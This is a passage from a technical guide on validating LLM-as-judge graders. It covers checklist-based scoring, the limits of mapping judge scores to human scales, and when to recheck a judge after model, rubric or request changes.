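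*RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turns the rubric into a fixed checklist before grading starts. The judge scores each item 0, 1 or 2 and copies supporting quotes from the text. Software checks that the quotes are real and limits the score if there are too few. A regression combines the scores for different qualities with a count of invalid quotes, and a final step matches the results to the spread of human scores.

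With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with people on student essays was 0.71, against 0.49 for the best of three other methods. Agreement was measured with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. On summaries, the gain was much smaller, from 0.33 to 0.36. The other methods also adjusted their scores to the human scale, so the advantage probably came from the checklist, the quotes or the regression.

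#### What a mapping cannot recover

A mapping can't separate two answers if the judge gives both the same output. If the judge gives a 3 to both the chicken answer, which people scored 5, and a padded answer, which people scored 3, the best compromise is to map that 3 to a 4. That is one point too low for the chicken answer and one point too high for the padded one.

More human labels would not help, because the average squared error of any mapping is at least

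the average variance of human scores among answers with identical judge output

In this example, the variance is 1. To reduce it, the judge has to record something that distinguishes the two answers, such as whether the extra content is useful context or padding. If the judge records this correctly, a mapping can raise the chicken answer to 5 and leave the padded one at 3.

This probably explains much of the improvement when Hashemi, Kola and their colleagues used several criteria. But general criteria may still not be enough, because a judge can make the same mistake when rating conciseness by counting the probe advice as padding. The developer should therefore check a mapping separately on useful and padded answers, using held-out labels or the added-content test described earlier.

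### When to check again

A judge that passed its final check can become inaccurate if something it depends on changes. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The team had to investigate to confirm that the judge had changed and not the product.

The table lists the changes that should trigger a new check, and whether the existing human labels are still useful.

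| What changed | Existing human labels | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge model or its version | Still valid | Rescore the labelled answers |
| The rubric's wording, with the same standard | Still valid | Rescore, and compare the change with the noise floor |
| What the rubric counts as a good answer | Out of date | Have people grade the answers again |
| The model that writes the answers | Valid only for the old model's answers | Label a sample of the new model's answers |
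| The mix of requests | Valid for response types already covered | Reweight the types, and label answers for any new type |

After any of these changes, the developer should also refit the score mappings and re-estimate sensitivity and specificity, since the old values come from the old setup.

A fixed set of labelled answers makes changes in the judge easy to notice. The developer reruns the judge on the set every week, and before and after each upgrade. If more verdicts change than in an ordinary rerun, the developer should hold back new results until someone has found the cause. Keeping the same model version for as long as the vendor allows makes unexpected changes less likely.

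The fixed set contains only old answers, so it can't show whether the answers have changed. A new model's answers therefore need their own labels. Labeling the 50 to 200 responses that Landesberg and Narayan recommend, divided among the response types that matter most, is a reasonable start.

Changes in the requests can be just as hard to see. Khanmohammadi and colleagues studied how a hospital could use labelled questions to limit the error rate among the answers it accepts without review. They warn that this limit is no longer guaranteed after a change of scanner, patients or style of question, and that the hospital must then label new questions and repeat the check. For a general assistant, a similar change might be a new group of users who ask for explanations instead of short facts. The developer can watch for this by tracking the share of each response type, the average length of answers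 and the judge's pass rate for each type. The developer can also have people label a few recent answers every month, even if these numbers haven't changed.
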